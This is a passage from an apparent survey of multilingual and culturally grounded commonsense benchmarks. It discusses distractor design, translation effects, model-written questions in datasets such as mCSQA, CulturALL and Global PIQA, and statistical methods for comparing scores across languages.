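Chiu and colleagues tried to stop models from answering by elimination by having them judge each option as true or false without seeing the others. A model had to judge all four options correctly to get credit, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 6.25% (0.5⁴). OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models they tested, scored 61.4%, down from 89.6% on the multiple-choice version. They suggest that models had been guessing the most likely option without knowing the answer.

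The lower score may have other causes, such as stricter scoring. o1 had to judge all four options correctly to get a question right, a strict requirement like the one for Macaron's pairs of true and false statements. A model that judges single options correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 61% of the time. o1 may therefore have been about as accurate on single options as on the original questions. Lucky guesses explain little of the drop, since o1's score still falls from 0.86 to 0.59 after correction for guessing. The program that matched options to country names shows that a shortcut exists, but doesn't show that o1 used it.

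The comparison between models and people is also uneven. Chiu and colleagues report a human score of 92.4% for both versions, but the five annotators for each question saw all four options together and could tick more than one, whereas the models judged each option in isolation. The human score is probably too high, because the same annotators' votes determined the key, which required agreement from at least four of them.

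Judging each option separately is most useful when several are correct. A question about the utensils that Chinese people use has two good answers, chopsticks and spoons, but a model can get an ordinary multiple-choice version right by knowing only the more typical one. CulturalBench has 142 questions with more than one correct answer. In the true/false version, models averaged 20.9% on these and 49.6% on the other questions, while people scored only 6.1 points lower on these than on the others. The chance level is the same for both sets of questions, so guessing cannot explain the difference. The models evidently tended to accept the most typical answer and reject other true ones.

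### When two answers are defensible

Making the distractors in a commonsense question more plausible usually also makes it more likely that one of them is correct. Some kinds of test avoid this problem. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), a model has to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake, and the distractors are sentences without mistakes. Two versions of the test differ only in whether the distractors are all simple sentences or include complex ones. A complex sentence may be harder to check, but it is still a wrong answer because it contains no mistake.

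*Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) gives figures for the trade-off between difficulty and validity in English fill-in-the-gap tests. An expert judged 8.4% of the hard model-generated distractors to be invalid, compared with 5.0% of the original ones. The difference is larger for whole questions, because most have several distractors. If a question has three and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is invalid rises from about 14% to about 23%. These figures are approximate because they rest on one person's judgment.

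*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* measures ambiguity in commonsense questions using ratings of individual options. The researchers took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, an English set about social situations. Each option received five plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated two options of the same question, so no one could choose by elimination.

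In 22.4% of the questions in each set, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct. One question asks how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and making up for the failure. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not marked correct. All three are reasonable, and the question doesn't include enough information to choose between them.

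The 22.4% is not an error rate. With five raters, one or two people can produce a difference of 0.6, and when other annotators saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the answer key in over 87% of questions. Still, when the researchers inspected the questions where the ratings and the key differed, they found clear faults in most of them. The most common were ambiguity and options that did not fit the question.

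Questions where the top-rated option is not the key can make models look worse relative to people than they are. On the CommonsenseQA questions used to test the models, GPT-4 scored 84.3% and people 87.4%. Most of that gap came from the questions where the top-rated option was not the key, on which GPT-4 scored 59.3% and people 70.4%. On the rest, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and people 92.6%.

All the raters lived in the United States, so their ratings can't show which questions would need a different key in another country. For a wedding question with a suit as the key, Americans might rate the suit highly while people in Jakarta rate it poorly. Repeating the ratings in each country would reveal such differences before anyone tested a model. If raters in Jakarta scored a different option highest, the question would need a different key there. If their top two options were nearly tied, it would need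 a new distractor or a more specific stem. The same paper mentions that other researchers have already used plausibility ratings to write questions contrasting Ghana and the United States.

BLEnD's method can also produce two defensible answers, because its lists of local answers are incomplete. When asked which languages other than English their country's schools teach, the five South Korean respondents named Japanese, Chinese and French. Some South Korean schools also teach German, which all five Greek respondents named for Greece. German could therefore become a distractor in the South Korean question even though it is a correct answer.

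*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) also takes each option from a different country or region. Its annotators check the finished questions and flag those with more than one correct answer for removal. Liang and colleagues instead cut some questions to three options when several answers could be correct. This keeps more questions but raises the accuracy expected from guessing on the three-option questions from 25% to 33.3%, which can distort comparisons between countries if some have more of these questions than others.

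### Will hard distractors stay hard after translation?

Some benchmark makers test wrong answers on a model while writing them, and revise them until the model fails. Researchers call this adversarial filtering when a program selects the answers. The resulting questions are hard for that model, but not necessarily for later ones. SWAG, an English benchmark built with this method in 2018, contains questions about what happens next in a short scene. Talmor and colleagues noted that same year that BERT had already reached human level on it.

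The difficulty can carry over to other models in the same language. In a pilot for CulturalBench, writers revised their English questions while testing them on GPT-3.5. By the tenth revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy had fallen from 48.9% to 37.5%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by almost as much, from 60.9% to 50.0%, although the writers had not tested their questions on it. Both models came from OpenAI, however, and may have been trained on similar text.

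Translation can remove what made a distractor tempting. One CommonsenseQA question asks how a car might get off a freeway, with "exit ramp" as the key and "driveway" as a distractor. "Driveway" contains "drive" and shares "way" with "freeway", which may attract a model that relies on word associations. In French, a driveway is an *allée*, which has no such connection to *autoroute* (motorway). The key becomes *bretelle de sortie*, and a natural translation of the stem uses the related verb *sortir* (to exit), which hints at the correct answer. The translation is accurate, but the French question is probably easier.

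Translation can also turn two distractors into the same word, as it does with "roast" and "broil" in the Japanese cake question. If the correct answer is still a different word, a model can reject both distractors, because only one option can be correct. Grammar can eliminate distractors too. If a Spanish question stem ends with the feminine article *una*, every masculine noun among the options is wrong, whatever it means.

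The language of the question may also change which country's rules a model applies. In the German drinking question, 21 is a tempting option if the model applies American rules. It may be more likely to apply German rules when the question is in German, which would make 21 easy to reject. Translation can also make distractors harder, for example by replacing a familiar English word with a rare one in Tamil. But then a lower score may reflect the model's vocabulary rather than its common sense.

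SANITY suggests a way to measure these effects. Researchers could give a model the same questions in English and Tamil, once with the tuned distractors and once with random ones. If the tuned distractors lowered accuracy by 35 points in English but only 15 in Tamil, translation would have removed much of their difficulty. The researchers would also need to check that the model scores about equally well in both languages with random distractors, to rule out a general weakness in Tamil.

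## Can language models write or adapt the questions?

Much of the cost of writing questions separately in each language goes to paying native speakers. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) spent more than $3,000 on about 3,000 questions, half in Indonesian and half in Sundanese, written by 12 native speakers. A language model can write a question for less than a cent. For comparison, Putri and colleagues also had models write two more sets, one by adapting English questions and one from scratch.

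### Adapted and generated questions in Indonesian and Sundanese

The adapted set started from CommonsenseQA. Programs looked for questions with foreign names or places, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each question's concept was relevant locally, for example whether there is snow in West Java. These checks picked out about 2,000 of 12,000 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote for Indonesia. In a trial of adapting questions straight into Sundanese, 90% of the samples had errors. For "bald eagle", GPT-4 Turbo gave the Javan hawk-eagle in Indonesian but a non-existent *garuda puspa* ("eagle flower") in Sundanese. The researchers therefore used Google Translate to translate the Indonesian adaptations into Sundanese.

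For the generated set, GPT-4 Turbo received the same list of concepts, such as *kerupuk* (crackers), as the native speakers and wrote the questions, answer options and correct answers directly in each language. The researchers then checked 158 adapted and 300 generated questions per language for errors.

| Share without errors | Indonesian (%) | Sundanese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted: question text | 75.3 | 15.2 |
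| Generated: question text | 68.7 | 51.0 |
| Adapted: options | 62.7 | 38.6 |
| Generated: options | 93.0 | 58.7 |

A question counted as faulty if it had any error, however small. More than half of the faulty generated questions in Indonesian had only typing or punctuation mistakes, so the generated questions were probably no worse than the adapted ones. In the adapted Sundanese set, 41% of the questions had translation errors, so the 15.2% largely reflects the quality of Google Translate's Sundanese at the time. Generating questions directly in Sundanese avoided translation errors, but in 32% of cases the options were in the wrong language, usually Indonesian. About 6% of the generated Indonesian questions and 8% of the Sundanese ones had invalid options, mostly because none was correct.

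Adaptation also made the content repetitive. GPT-4 Turbo replaced "beaver" and so many other concepts with "komodo", the giant lizard, that komodos dominated the adapted set. Each replacement may be reasonable, but together they represent Indonesian life poorly, because komodos live on a few islands in the east of the country and most Indonesians have never encountered one.

### Why were the generated questions easier?

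Most of the models that Putri and colleagues tested scored higher on the generated questions than on the native speakers' questions. Correcting the errors changed the scores only slightly. The gap was especially large for MistralOrca, a small model trained mostly on English, so GPT-4 Turbo's familiarity with its own writing can't fully explain it. The generated questions apparently required less local knowledge. For the concept *kerupuk*, a native speaker wrote a question about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind of cracker, while GPT-4 Turbo generated one about the main ingredient of crackers in general.

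The answer options also made the native speakers' questions easier. GPT-4 Turbo answered about 90% of the Indonesian questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but only 75% of a sample of 100 in its own words. If it knew 75% of the answers and guessed randomly among five options on the rest, it would score 80%, so the options must have helped it eliminate wrong answers or recall the right one. For example, it could pick out the song that Indonesians sing during the moment of silence in a flag ceremony, but could not name it without the options. Many of its other wrong answers were too general, such as ones that ignored the Indonesian setting. Options listing Indonesian dishes or customs would have made that setting clear.

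### How GPT-3.5 wrote mCSQA

Sakai and colleagues used a model for most of the work on mCSQA, the benchmark behind the cake question with five cooking verbs. It covers English, Japanese, Chinese, German, Portuguese, Dutch, French and Russian, and follows the CommonsenseQA recipe with GPT-3.5 in place of the question writers:

1. A program draws up to 6,000 groups of three linked concepts per language from ConceptNet. Spanish had too few groups, so the researchers left it out.
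2. GPT-3.5 writes the three questions for each group. The prompt is in the language of the question and forbids using any of the three concepts in the stem.
3. GPT-3.5 rereads each question and rewrites it if it sounds unnatural. It changed 3.5% of the Portuguese questions and 76.5% of the Japanese ones.
4. GPT-3.5 adds two distractors, seeing the three existing options but not the question.
5. GPT-3.5 tries to answer the finished question. If it succeeds, the question enters the benchmark as "easy". If it fails, two crowd workers check the question, which enters as "hard" if both accept the key.

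This cost $0.002 per question, compared with $0.33 for CommonsenseQA. More than half of the money went to the crowd workers, although they saw only a minority of the questions.

Some of the resulting questions would be very hard to get by translation. One Japanese question asks for a popular female singer who writes her own songs, and the options are sweetfish, loach, seaweed, eel and salmon. The Japanese word for sweetfish is *ayu*, which is also the nickname of the singer Ayumi Hamasaki.

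Step 4 is harder to defend. Sakai and colleagues hid the question to keep question writing separate from question answering, but a model that can't see the question can't tell whether a distractor it adds is also a correct answer. For example, one Portuguese question asks how to show affection to a pet. The listed answer is *fazer carinho* (to stroke it), and one of the added distractors is *abraçar* (to hug it), which seems just as good. Sakai and colleagues relied on the human check to remove such cases, but nobody checked this question because GPT-3.5 had chosen the listed answer.

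The same happened with a German question about which type of secondary school prepares pupils for the *Abitur*, the school-leaving exam that qualifies them for university. The answer marked correct is *Gymnasium*, but one of the distractors is the comprehensive school (*Gesamtschule*), and many of these prepare pupils for the exam too. Of the 10,844 test questions in the eight languages, 8,159 (75%) are "easy" ones that no crowd worker checked.

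### One model as writer, filter and test-taker

GPT-3.5 was also evaluated on the finished test, as was its successor, GPT-4. The table shows their scores without worked examples, next to the share of easy questions in each language. The human scores are based on the majority votes of five new crowd workers on 100 test questions.

| Language | Easy questions (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | People (%) |
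|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 93 |
| Japanese | 76.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 95 |
| Chinese | 64.0 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 87 |
| German | 81.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 96 |
| Portuguese | 78.0 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 93 |
| Dutch | 82.2 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 97 |
| French | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 92 |
| Russian | 53.8 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 94 |

GPT-3.5's score is within two points of the share of easy questions in every language, as expected, because "easy" means that GPT-3.5 had already answered the question correctly. The gap between GPT-3.5 and people therefore mostly reflects how often crowd workers let through questions that it had got wrong, although Sakai and colleagues took the gap between models and people as a sign that a model can write questions that are hard enough for itself.

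GPT-4's scores also stay close to the share of easy questions, so the two OpenAI models probably made many of the same mistakes. In Chinese, GPT-4 scored 65.6%, while XLM-R, a much older and smaller model, scored 74.1%. XLM-R had trained on 12,159 of mCSQA's Chinese questions and may have learned patterns in GPT-3.5's writing, but it also was not used to decide which questions were hard.

The filter also distorts comparisons between languages. GPT-4 scored 34 points lower in Russian than in Dutch, while people scored only three points lower. The Russian set has far more hard questions because GPT-3.5 failed more of the questions it had written in Russian. One of these hard questions asks what sound a contented cat makes. The correct answer is the noun *urchanie* (purring), and all four distractors are verbs, including the ordinary verb for purring, so a Russian speaker could find the answer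 from grammar alone.

Sakai and colleagues also used mCSQA to study transfer, meaning how well a model trained on questions in one language does in another. They trained a separate version of XLM-R in each of the eight languages and compared how the versions did on each language's test. Versions trained in a different language from the test usually scored no more than 10% below the version trained in the same language on easy questions, but over 20% below it on hard ones. In English, these losses would be about 8 points from 82.8% and 12 points from 58.6%. The researchers concluded that hard questions need language-specific training. This fits questions like the one about the singer, but people also did worse on the hard questions. The researchers accept that some of these may be flawed, and a model can't use knowledge from another language to answer a question whose key is arbitrary.

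### Do newer models write better questions?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are now very old. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) tested six somewhat newer models on short stories in Javanese and Sundanese. Each story has four sentences and two possible endings, one of them wrong. Two native speakers rated 50 stories per language from each source, and the table gives the share that both speakers considered correct or culturally relevant.

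| Source | Sundanese: correct (%) | Sundanese: relevant (%) | Javanese: correct (%) | Javanese: relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 100 | 96 | 100 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86 | 92 | 92 | 74 |
| Corrected translation | 100 | 14 | 100 | 18 |

The two best models matched the native writers on cultural relevance but made more mistakes, especially in Sundanese. The translations scored poorly on relevance, even though they came from Indonesian stories and native speakers had replaced names and foods. Part of that difference comes from the choice of topics, because the writers and models were given a list that included weddings, religious holidays and traditional games, and the translated stories did not follow it. Pranida and colleagues used the model-written stories only for training and had people write or correct all the test questions, which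 seems wise given that the models had an error rate of up to 20%.

By 2026 the quality of models' language had become less of a problem, at least in larger languages. For *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 960 short-answer questions about history, geography, social life and celebrities, and translated them so that each was available in six languages. The researchers checked the originals and also used 960 professionally translated MMLU questions. An audit of both sets of translations found most of the defects in the professional ones, usually in the answer options. Claude's questions had no options to mistranslate, so the comparison favours it, but professional translation evidently doesn't guarantee quality either.

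Language models still have more difficulty choosing local content than writing correct sentences. *CultureSynth* (2025) used models to write cultural questions in seven languages. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the answers high-quality but only 83.9% of the questions culturally relevant. A question counted as relevant if its answer varied between cultures or if it contained something specific to one culture.

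The language in which a model drafts also affects how local the content is. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, GPT-4o wrote statements in English and in local languages about what people in several countries do and what follows from it. Native speakers judged 80.8% of the English statements about China to be culturally specific, against 59.1% of the Chinese ones. For Egypt, the figures were 56.9% and 13.4%. Indonesian was the only local language to score higher than English, at 42.1% against 40.0%, and even there the English statements were more often correct. A team using a similar model might therefore get more local material if the model drafts in English and a native speaker translates. Macaron's annotators followed the same order, but it would rarely produce a question about an idiom like *gigit jari*.

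People can also base questions on a model's mistakes. In *TALES* (2025), people marked cultural errors in stories that models had written, and the marked passages became 1,683 questions in English and 13 Indian languages. This method focuses the questions on things that models get wrong, and people rather than a model supply the knowledge.

### Can models check the questions?

Human checking limits how much money a model can save, so some projects use models for checking too. *MCEval* (2025) produced tens of thousands of cultural questions with separate model "agents" for writing, rephrasing and translating, each with a verifier agent that could send work back. However, if the writer and its verifier make the same mistake about a country, the verifier will not catch it.

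Permadi and colleagues measured how reliable such a check is for their two-step Indonesian questions by having people rate some of the questions a model had already judged. The model identified most of the acceptable questions, but about 22% of the questions it accepted may have been unacceptable, so they added another check based on the structure of the questions. Some Global PIQA teams also had models draft questions, but kept few of the drafts.

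Models may be more dependable when they write distractors to a precise specification. In *CultureForest* (2026), GPT-4.1 receives three norms of a culture and writes four options. The correct option should follow all three norms, and each distractor should break a different one and follow the other two. Someone who knows only two of the norms can then eliminate two distractors but not the third. Three people checked the options, and 97.7% of the questions or options examined met the full specification. The figure was 99.6% under a looser standard that let distractors break more than one norm. The checkers had to rely on the listed norms and ignore their own knowledge, so these figures show that GPT-4.1 followed instructions, not that people in the culture observe the norms.

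### Do model-written tests favour their writers?

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test, take all three tests and score everyone's answers. They measured a model's bias towards itself as

bias = (its average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

When translating from four languages into English, Claude Opus 4 had an average rank of 1.12 on its own test, where 1 is the best, and 1.56 and 1.78 on the other two. Its bias is its rank on its own test minus the mean of the other two ranks, or 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. A negative bias means that a model favours itself. The other two models had biases of −0.26 and −0.29, and all three ranked themselves first.

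Much of this bias came from the scoring, since the biases shrank to between −0.09 and −0.24 when an independent program scored the translations. A multiple-choice test is closer to independent scoring, because the answer key is fixed before anyone takes the test. But if the model that wrote the questions also chose the key, its mistakes are marked as correct answers, and it gets credit for repeating them.

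The bias was strongest in languages with little text online, where each model repeated a few patterns of its own, much as GPT-4 Turbo did with the komodo. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) found several causes of bias in models that write benchmarks, so greater variety alone is unlikely to eliminate it.

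A model-written test can also be misleading without favouring its writer. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two English reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. Researchers who compared questions side by side often preferred the model's, which followed the guidelines more closely. Yet all five models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the new version of DROP. On CondaQA, the ranking changed:

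| Model | Human-written CondaQA (%) | Model-written CondaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the writer) | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o went from last to first, while the model that wrote the questions gained only three points. The two models that gained most were other OpenAI models, which may have had similar training, though five models are too few to establish a pattern. The ranking would have changed even if the writing model had been left out of the comparison.

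Models can write hard questions in some fields. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, had models assemble problems involving documents, computer code and mathematics from simpler parts and check each part separately. The leading models of the time scored only 40% to 60% on these problems. Commonsense questions about a culture, such as what people in Jakarta wear to weddings, are much harder to check part by part.

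A more direct safeguard is to include human-written questions in the same test. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) combines 12,702 model-written reading questions with 10,389 that people had already written for human readers. If a pattern appears only in the model-written questions, the model that wrote them may have caused it.

### CulturALL

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divided the work on *CulturALL* between people and several models. The benchmark has 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Each question describes a practical situation, such as planning a trip or buying something online, without naming the local knowledge needed to solve it.

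The questions came from four sources. Annotators wrote some from experience and based others on questions written in another language. GPT-4o rewrote questions from six existing benchmarks, including GeoMLAMA and CulturalBench, and drafted more from 3,518 pages found online, mainly posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The searches were in Chinese even when they were about other countries, so this material probably leans towards what Chinese travellers and expatriates notice.

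GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max then attempted each question. If at least two answered correctly, an annotator tried to make the question harder by choosing a rarer example, changing the amount of context or combining two facts. For instance, "Hong Kong" might become the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. In the final review, annotators accepted 75.0% of the questions, revised 8.1% and rejected 16.9%.

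Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). Earlier GPT and Claude models had helped to select the questions and no Gemini model had, so the similar scores suggest that the selection did not put GPT and Claude models at a great disadvantage.

The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. Lin and colleagues removed every question that all 15 tested combinations of model and settings had solved, but did not report how many they removed. If they removed 500, Gemini's score with those questions included would be 53%. They also labelled a question "hard" if at most four of the 15 combinations solved it, so the average score on hard questions could not exceed 27% (4/15).

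CulturALL reports no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the remaining questions local people could answer. The 15 volunteer annotators included native speakers of only ten of the 14 languages. The Spanish, Korean, Japanese and English annotators were Chinese people who had studied those languages. The only Arabic annotator was Moroccan, although the regions covered include Iraq, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. If every model answers a question about Baghdad incorrectly, a Moroccan reviewer may not be able to tell whether the question is difficult or contains an error.

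## Can scores be compared when each language has its own questions?

In *Global PIQA*, no model scores above 72% on questions that Lingala speakers wrote in their own language, while the best model reaches 96% on questions that Isoko speakers wrote in theirs. Lingala is a major language of Central Africa and Isoko a small one in Nigeria, so the result is surprising if these scores measure how well models know each community. But the Lingala questions may be harder. On the parallel questions that *Global PIQA* also has in both languages, the best scores are 92% in Lingala and 60% in Isoko.

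### How volunteers built the two sets

The independently written set has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, including some dialects and some languages written in two scripts. Volunteer researchers in 146 groups wrote the questions, and the organizers offered them co-authorship instead of pay. In the guidelines, the organizers asked for two options that were as similar as possible, with one clearly right and the other clearly wrong but not absurd.

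Beyond that, the groups chose their own methods. One spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. One Polish writer started from physics experiments that people can do at home, and a team writing in Lingala covered cassava, termite cooking and river transport. An Estonian group tested its questions on six models and dropped or edited the questions that all six answered correctly.

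The organizers machine-translated the submissions into English to inspect them, and dropped about 2,000 of the 31,000, including abstract puzzles and very easy questions. One native English speaker then marked a question as culturally specific if it described a local tradition or saying, if its answer probably varied by region, or if it contained a word with no good English equivalent. The organizers took these questions first when choosing the final 100 for each language, which raised their share from 40.8% to 59.9%. The share still ranges from 3% in Canadian French to 100% in Tunisian Arabic.

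Native speakers then reviewed the chosen questions in most of the languages and changed 7.3% of them. In Malayalam, they replaced 22 questions that made no sense.

For the parallel set, two native English speakers wrote 109 questions on topics such as the properties of objects, time, space and counting, and avoided local customs. Two Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the results. The organizers had the models translate each question and option separately, because a model given them together sometimes "corrected" the wrong options. The correctors changed an average of about 25 characters per question, or 12.9% of the text. In Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, the average was 274 characters, so they must have rewritten most questions almost completely.

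### What broke in translation

One question depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it. At least 25 of the 131 varieties use the same verb for both, so the organizers removed the question from every language. They removed five others because of ambiguities in the English or in translation, which left 103 questions.

Colour words caused a different problem in Urhobo, also spoken in Nigeria. According to the Urhobo-speaking contributor, the language has only three colour terms, for red, white and black, so the translation uses adapted English words for blue and yellow. The question was kept, but a model that has read little Urhobo may never have seen those words. Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east and west, so the organizers dropped two questions about directions from the Ekpeye version only. A strict comparison between Ekpeye and another language should therefore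 leave those two questions out of the other language's score.

Machine translation can also affect scores without introducing any error. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models trained to give a probability for each option. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a machine translation by a language model. On Belebele, a reading test, they averaged 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the machine translations. The machine translation was easier than the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because machine translations stay closer to the English wording.

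In Global PIQA, much of Gemini's wording probably remains in languages that needed few corrections, whereas the Ekpeye text is mostly human work. This may exaggerate the gap in scores between those languages and Ekpeye. But on Belebele, scores for the two kinds of translation differed by less than four points, and the gaps in Global PIQA are far larger.

### Scores by region and language

On the parallel questions, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B averages 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scores 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye. The Ekpeye score is close to the chance level of 25%, so Gemini may be mostly guessing there. GPT-5.4 also does worst in Ekpeye, at 28%.

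Newer models have come out since these, which date from early 2026, but even these scored too high in most languages to leave much room for comparison. The best score on the parallel questions is at least 90% in all but six varieties. The four languages below 80% are Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, all spoken in Nigeria. The scores of 98% in Hindi and 99% in German differ by one question, which is too small a difference to show which language the models handle better.

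Reports of newer models are less useful for this purpose because they tend to give an average over all languages, if they give a score at all. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists *Global PIQA* scores of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 89.8% for Qwen3.6 Plus. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a newer model, does not include the benchmark. An average over 136 varieties can also hide a complete failure in one of them. If a model's accuracy in Idoma fell from 75% to the chance level of 50%, its average would drop by only 0.2 points.

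### Why Lingala falls and Isoko rises

The table shows the best score in each language before and after correcting for guessing, which is necessary because questions in the two sets have different numbers of options.

| Language | Parallel (%) | Independently written (%) | Parallel, corrected (%) | Independently written, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| Swahili | 98 | 90 | 97 | 80 |
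| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 | 93 | 52 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 | 89 | 44 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 | 55 | 78 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 | 47 | 92 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 | 16 | 50 |

The correction increases Lingala's drop from 20 points to 45 and Isoko's rise from 36 points to 45. The standard error is about 10 points for the corrected drop and 8 for the corrected rise, so either change is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The two scores in each row of the table may come from different models, because each is the best model's score.

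*Global PIQA* interprets the drops in Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that models know these cultures less well than the languages, but warns that the independently written questions vary a lot in difficulty. The same interpretation does not work for Isoko, because it would mean that models know Isoko customs very well but have trouble with the language, which they must understand to answer questions about the customs. More likely, the independently written Isoko questions are easier, or their wording gives away the answer.

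The share of culturally specific questions doesn't explain much either. It is 53% in Lingala and 40% in Isoko, too small a difference to produce such opposite results. The best score is 100% in Tunisian Arabic, where every question is culturally specific, but 70% in Sundanese, where only 6% are. This is partly because the label is broad. A question that mentions a local dish counts as culturally specific even when anyone could work out the answer without knowing the dish.

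Score differences between languages may also come from who wrote the questions. Two groups wrote the Lingala questions, while a single group wrote all the questions in Isoko, Urhobo and Idoma and designed them to cover particular linguistic structures. The difficulty of the questions in those three languages may come as much from that design as from the knowledge of Nigerian life they require.

The two sets of questions in Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, differ in script, writers and content. The Bengali-script questions come from a group that mainly adapted textbooks on reasoning, and 17% of them are culturally specific, while all of the Meitei-script questions are. The best score is 91% on the Bengali-script questions and 64% on the Meitei-script ones, and any of the three differences could account for the gap.

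### How much precision do shared questions add?

Separate sets also give a less precise comparison than parallel questions, as the example of English and Tamil showed, and this matters more with 100 questions per language than with 500. Suppose a model scores *p*₁ = 90% in one language and *p*₂ = 84% in another. If *N* is the number of questions in each set, the standard error of the difference between separate sets is

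√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*N* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*N*]

which is about 4.7 points here. The gap of 6 points is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose the questions are parallel, and the model gets *b* = 7 of them right only in the first language and *c* = 1 right only in the second. The gap is still 6 points, but its standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*] / *N*

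or about 2.8 points. Separate sets would need almost 300 questions per language to be as precise.

The gain from sharing questions depends on the model missing mostly the same ones in both languages. If its mistakes in one language were unrelated to those in the other, it would get about 14 questions right only in the first language and about 8 only in the second. The standard error would then be 4.7 points, the same as with separate questions.

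Even the 2.8-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on just eight questions. If the two languages were equally easy for the model, each of the eight would be as likely to favor one language as the other, and a split of 7 to 1 or more in either direction would happen 7% of the time. A tester who compared English with 130 other languages would find several such splits by chance. A pattern across many models or several tests is therefore more reliable than one gap in one language.

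Du and colleagues combined 19 sets of parallel questions, including XCOPA, in English and 13 other languages. They excluded local exams and other separately written tests from their comparisons between languages because difficulty could vary. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping each question's results in the two languages together. Accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower in the other languages than in English, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.0. The gap was 1.7 points in German and 7.8 in Tamil.

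The interval is narrow enough that the gap would probably stay about the same with other questions from the same sources, but translation may still have made some questions easier or harder.

### Finding the questions that changed

Dhar and colleagues found differential item functioning in translated mathematics problems, which means that a question is harder in one language than in another for test-takers of equal ability. Organizers of international school tests such as PISA have long had to check for it. The question about melting and dissolving sugar would probably show this effect in the languages that use one verb for both.

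The difficulty lies in the words "of equal ability". Models may do worse in Swahili because they know less Swahili, and that lowers their scores on every question. To separate such a general weakness from changes in individual questions, testers use anchor questions, which they assume to be equally difficult in both languages. Dhar and colleagues did this with both their mathematics and their exam questions:

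1. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.
2. As anchors, they took the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across the languages.
3. They shifted the difficulty scale of each language so that its anchors lined up with the English ones.
4. They then tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of −0.5 in English and 1.5 in Swahili, while the anchors are on average 0.8 higher in Swahili. Of the 2.0 increase in the question's difficulty, 0.8 reflects the models' general weakness in Swahili and the remaining 1.2 is specific to this question. That 1.2 alone would lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 23%.

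Dhar and colleagues found that, on average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions they tested had changed significantly compared with English. In Swahili, 69% of the exam questions had. The typical effect of a significant change was about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. The shares of changed questions are probably too high, because the models should not count as independent test-takers. They came from a public leaderboard on which many entries are variants of the same few base models, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

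The choice of anchors is another weakness. If a translator made every Swahili question slightly awkward, the anchors would become harder too, and the method would underestimate how well the models know Swahili. It can identify questions that changed more than the others, but not a fault that they all share. Native speakers could choose better anchors by checking which questions lose nothing in translation.

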